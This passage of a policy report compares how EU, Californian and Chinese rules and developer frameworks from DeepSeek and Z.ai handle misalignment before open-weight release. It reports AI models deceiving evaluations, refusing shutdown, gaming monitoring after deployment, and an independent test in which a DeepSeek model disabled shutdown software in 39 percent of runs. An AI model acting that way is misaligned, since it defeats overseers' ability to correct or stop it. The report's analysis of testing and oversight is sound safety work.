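On the published evidence, gpt-oss-120b is graded "named" and the other three models "absent". OpenAI's work would have earned the highest grade if the grades covered misuse of a model's biology and hacking skills. That work shows that a developer can make a worst-case test part of its decision to release a model when it wants to.

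Thin assessments of the three models below the EU threshold broke no safety duty, and for the weaker models they may have done little harm. If Mistral's model is covered, however, the company either gave the AI Office a full loss-of-control analysis that the public can't see, or failed to meet its commitments. The AI Office can find out which by asking for the Model Report and checking whether anyone tested the version that included the last three weeks of training.

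## Chinese open-weight developers

For most of 2026, the strongest open-weight models came from China. On 30 April, the top three open-weight models on an index that combines several capability tests were Chinese, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro each scored 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52, while the best closed model, GPT-5.5, scored 60. In September, a comparison cited by Xiaomi ranked the company's newer model first among open-weight models, followed by Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

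A more recent ranking comes from the website Arena, which asks users to choose between two anonymous answers and turns the votes into scores. In the last full week of November, Kimi K3, which anyone can download, was the highest-placed Chinese model overall, 22nd with 1,488 points, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527. By the standard formula for such scores, a 39-point gap means that users would prefer Gemini about 56 percent of the time. That is a small advantage, though the votes measure taste more than ability.

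These models are also widely used. In the week after its release on 17 October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. No other model there processed more, according to the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. A fault in a model this popular would affect many operators.

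### Legal exposure

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi can all come under the AI Act by uploading weights that people in the EU can download. It is harder to tell which of their models the safety duties cover. Kimi K3 is a likely candidate because it has 2.8 trillion total parameters, but confirming this would also require knowing how many are active for each token.

None of the five has signed the Code, and the Commission hasn't named the Chinese companies that received the AI Office's requests for information in August.

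The EU has more practical power over those of the five developers that have other business in Europe. Xiaomi sells phones across Europe and Alibaba runs shopping and cloud services there, so both have European business to lose. A start-up that only uploads model weights has much less to lose.

Alibaba and Xiaomi easily exceed SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers, but the threshold matters only if they are also frontier developers. Outsiders can't tell from published figures whether either company has trained a model with enough compute to qualify. California would also have difficulty collecting a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States.

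A developer can try to avoid the EU's rules by excluding the EU from its licence, as Tencent, another Chinese company, did for Hunyuan-Large in 2024. Authorities can also restrict a service. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot over privacy, but the block didn't remove the model's weights from public repositories.

### What Chinese guidance asks

The most official Chinese text on loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, refined its classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing Chinese concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

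Some of that concern reached the leadership directly. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a report on that year's World AI Conference. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) similarly describes AI as already showing signs of accelerating self-improvement, and raises the possibility that its speed and direction will exceed what people can predict and control. One of the framework's five principles is preventing loss of control, though the same chapter calls innovation the first priority.

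The new version also analyses cases in which models deceived evaluations and refused shutdown commands, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean opinion article. An appendix on agents asks for:

- a unique identity for each agent
- the minimum permissions it needs
- human approval for high-risk actions
- removal of its passwords and leftover processes when it is retired.

These measures suit open weights fairly well because the company running a copy can carry them out without the original developer's help. However, the Code and SB 53 place few duties on that company.

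TC260's framework places lighter demands on the developer that publishes the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) reports that TC260 wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. A developer could do all of this without testing its model for misalignment before publishing it.

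TC260 prepared the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua. The framework is guidance from a standards committee, not a law with penalties. It can still shape behaviour because, according to OhmyNews, national standards, industry rules and company procedures build on it.

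In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a researcher at a state cyberspace institute describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. But an official in the same report says routine tests of safety guardrails and for hidden backdoors in open-source components still need to be developed.

### The frontier framework and the industry's promises

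The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI have written a more detailed text, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. They published the first version in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. The laboratory's risk reports, by Liu and colleagues, apply the first version.

The framework is voluntary and covers loss of control among other risks. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning. A model then falls into a green, yellow or red zone, which determines the safeguards it needs.

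The framework is poorly suited to open-weight models because, as Tse and colleagues point out, many of its procedures assume that the developer still controls deployment. Its yellow-zone safeguards rely on checking users' identities, filtering inputs and outputs, and supervising how people deploy the model.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. The commitments include safety testing and dedicated safety teams, but they don't make publishing a model's weights depend on a test for misalignment.

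Z.ai also joined the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which set a February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework. Nine months after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) still recorded no published safety framework from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek has since published a summary of its systemic-risk policy. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reported on 3 December 2026 that the policy sorts models into three levels by comparing them with other companies' models.

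| Level | How capable the model is | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Allowed |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but below the global frontier | After a red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails and explicit approval. DeepSeek must also consider a staged release. |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Only if DeepSeek can show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines, and records this internally |

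The L3 rule rightly puts the burden of proof on DeepSeek, which has to keep the weights private unless it can show that publishing them is safe. An inconclusive assessment should therefore stop the release. But outsiders would have trouble checking whether DeepSeek complied, because the required record is internal.

The rule for L1 is much weaker. It is based on the marginal-risk argument, which doesn't rule out hidden faults specific to the new model. DeepSeek could publish an L1 model without analysing it against any red line.

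A model's level can also change without any change to the model. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model in March that beats every open-weight rival but is still below the global frontier. It has to complete all the steps for L2 before publishing the weights. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model in April, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and DeepSeek can skip any remaining steps, even though Moonshot's release provides no evidence about whether DeepSeek's model accepts shutdown.

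Small differences in score could decide the level. On Arena's web development ranking in late November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 1,659 points and Kimi K3 had 1,658, a difference well within the margin of error. DeepSeek would need a rule for such ties, and should probably choose the higher level.

IT之家 describes DeepSeek's policy as focused on "dual-use" capabilities, which have both beneficial and harmful applications, but doesn't list the red lines. If the red lines include loss of control, DeepSeek has a process that could stop a release over that risk, at least for its strongest models. If they cover only weapons and cyberattacks, the policy doesn't address misalignment.

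DeepSeek's policy uses the EU's term "systemic risk", and its safety margin resembles the one the Code requires. The company may have written the policy partly with the AI Office in mind, though Chinese guidance could just as easily have prompted it.

### Z.ai and the excluded risk

Z.ai and Concordia AI wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* as a companion to version 2.0 of the general framework. It is the most thorough Chinese document on publishing weights, but it "deliberately does not cover loss-of-control". The two organizations say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release. They promise to add the risk if such evidence appears.

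This reasoning has some merit. Publishing a model doesn't make it deceptive, and Meta similarly considers loss of control about equally likely with any kind of deployment. But the risk also depends on how much harm a fault does before somebody corrects it, and the framework's own section on accidents provides evidence against the exclusion. It warns that many products may inherit a flaw from one open model, and that a fix works only if the companies behind those products install it. One of its examples of such a flaw is the ability to game monitoring after deployment, which could easily lead to loss of control.

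Waiting for evidence is also risky because the evidence is hard to collect. The framework acknowledges that developers can't see how people use downloaded copies. A lack of recorded cases could therefore mean that open release adds little risk, or that cases have occurred and nobody has noticed them.

The exclusion is partial. Tse and colleagues adopt the general framework's red lines, including those for loss of control, and recommend suspending a release when a model crosses one. They also list misalignment as a possible source of harm. For models that reason at length before answering, they want the model card to disclose whether a monitor reads the full reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains.

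The framework gives no advice on how much stricter developers should be about loss of control when a model's weights will be public. It does give such advice for misuse, recommending that developers set lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones and test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model through retraining. It also recommends repeating the affected tests when the release method changes, so results from a hosted version wouldn't automatically justify publishing its weights.

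Developers could extend most of this to misalignment without much difficulty. They could test the same retrained versions for sabotage and resistance to shutdown, and set a lower threshold for autonomy to account for operators who supervise their copies badly.

Whether a model crosses a threshold between zones depends on a "holistic judgment" about its capabilities, its surroundings, who might cause harm and how well society could cope. The framework attaches no numbers to these factors, so two developers could reasonably put the same model in different zones. It consists of recommendations to developers in general, not promises by Z.ai about its own models.

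Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, citing dual-use risks. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This order is also good for catching misalignment, since Z.ai could still have corrected or withheld the model before publishing the weights. But security partners looking for dangerous hacking skills wouldn't necessarily notice a model that disables its monitoring during routine work.

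### Applying the six questions

The table applies the six questions to DeepSeek's policy, as IT之家 describes it, and to Z.ai's framework and staged release.

| Question | DeepSeek | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own tendencies | Unclear. The policy focuses on dual-use capabilities. | Partly. Misalignment is a listed source of harm, but the framework leaves out loss of control. |
| Measured propensities | The levels depend on capability alone. | The recommended worst-case tests mainly concern capabilities. |
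| Published and retrained versions | Tests without guardrails from L2 upwards if the weights will be public | Yes, as a recommendation to simulate tampering |
| Behaviour under test | Not part of the three levels | Acknowledged, with advice to retest after material changes |
| A result that stops publication | Yes at L3, but the red lines may not cover misalignment | Yes in the red zone, without numerical limits |
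| An independent check | Yes, by Fangcun, but not as a condition of release | Yes, by security partners before release, for dual-use risks |

Fangcun's check is useful because DeepSeek did not pay for it or give the group private access. The model disabled shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 percent when told to allow shutdown. It often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. DeepSeek could report this rate in its next model card, along with a limit above which it would delay publication.

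Based on these company-wide documents alone, Z.ai gets a grade of "named" because its framework identifies misalignment as a source of harm. DeepSeek gets "absent", or "named" if its red lines include loss of control. Either company could earn "measured" for a particular model by reporting how often that model showed a relevant tendency. Fangcun's figures don't show what DeepSeek itself knew or considered, so they don't count towards DeepSeek's grade.

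The other three developers are harder to rate. Alibaba had no public framework in November 2025, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited it with being more open than its peers about its models' misalignment. An Alibaba model could therefore deserve "measured" if its documents give usable rates, even without a rule for stopping a release.

The index doesn't cover Moonshot or Xiaomi, although both have had models at the top of the open-weight rankings. For their models, readers have to start with the technical report and model card. High scores for coding or long tasks make it more important to know a model's propensities, but they don't show what those propensities are.

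### Do one-sided rules move open release elsewhere?

The Code binds only its signatories, and both the EU and California may struggle to enforce their laws against companies in China. Critics can therefore argue that the rules hold back careful developers and leave open release to less careful ones. If a company in Berlin can't get a strong open model from Meta, it can download one from Moonshot, which on this view leaves Europe with the same risk and less influence over the developers.

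The rankings fit this argument, since Meta, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed while Chinese companies publish the most capable open ones. A company's safety policy can have the same effect as a law. If Meta's own framework stops it from publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, some people who wanted them will choose a Chinese model.

The timing suggests that other causes matter more. Chinese developers already held the top three open-weight places at the end of April 2026, about three months before the Commission could enforce the EU's duties. SB 53 was in force by then, but it doesn't forbid any release. American companies also have a commercial reason to keep the weights of their best models private, because they sell access to those models. Mistral, a French company that signed the whole Code, published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October, after enforcement had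 begun.

A developer that cancelled an open release or moved it abroad, and gave the rules as its reason, would be better evidence of displacement. Tencent's licence comes closer to this than the rankings do, but it shows a company denying Europeans the right to use a model. That may reduce how many Europeans use the model, but it doesn't show the company taking over from a regulated competitor.

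Chinese developers have also moved towards more formal safety rules. DeepSeek and Z.ai both published documents on open release within about four months of the start of EU enforcement. Tse and colleagues cite the Code as a basis for developers' internal governance, so foreign rules are evidently part of the discussion. This suggests that Chinese developers pay some attention to those rules, but it doesn't show that the rules caused the change.

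Displacement to other models also matters less for misalignment than for misuse. An attacker can look for the least protected model, so strict rules for one developer may achieve little while an equally capable model is available elsewhere. Hidden misalignment mainly endangers the model's users and the people affected by their copies of it, so testing the model helps them even if other developers test nothing.

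This benefit could still disappear if too many users switched. In an invented example, testing cuts the chance of a serious hidden fault in one developer's model from 5 to 1 percent but delays the release, so some users choose an untested rival with a 10 percent chance of such a fault. The original users' average risk rises above 5 percent only if more than 44 percent of them switch. If the rival's chance were also 5 percent, the rule would reduce the average risk unless everybody switched. Critics therefore need evidence that many users would switch to a more dangerous model, not just that an alternative exists.

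The critics have a better argument against relative safety rules. Under DeepSeek's policy, the amount of checking its next model needs depends on the strongest open-weight model, no matter who published that model or how carelessly. One careless release could therefore lower the requirements for a developer that would otherwise have been more careful. DeepSeek could avoid this by adding a fixed limit, such as a level of autonomy above which it always tests for misalignment before publishing the weights.
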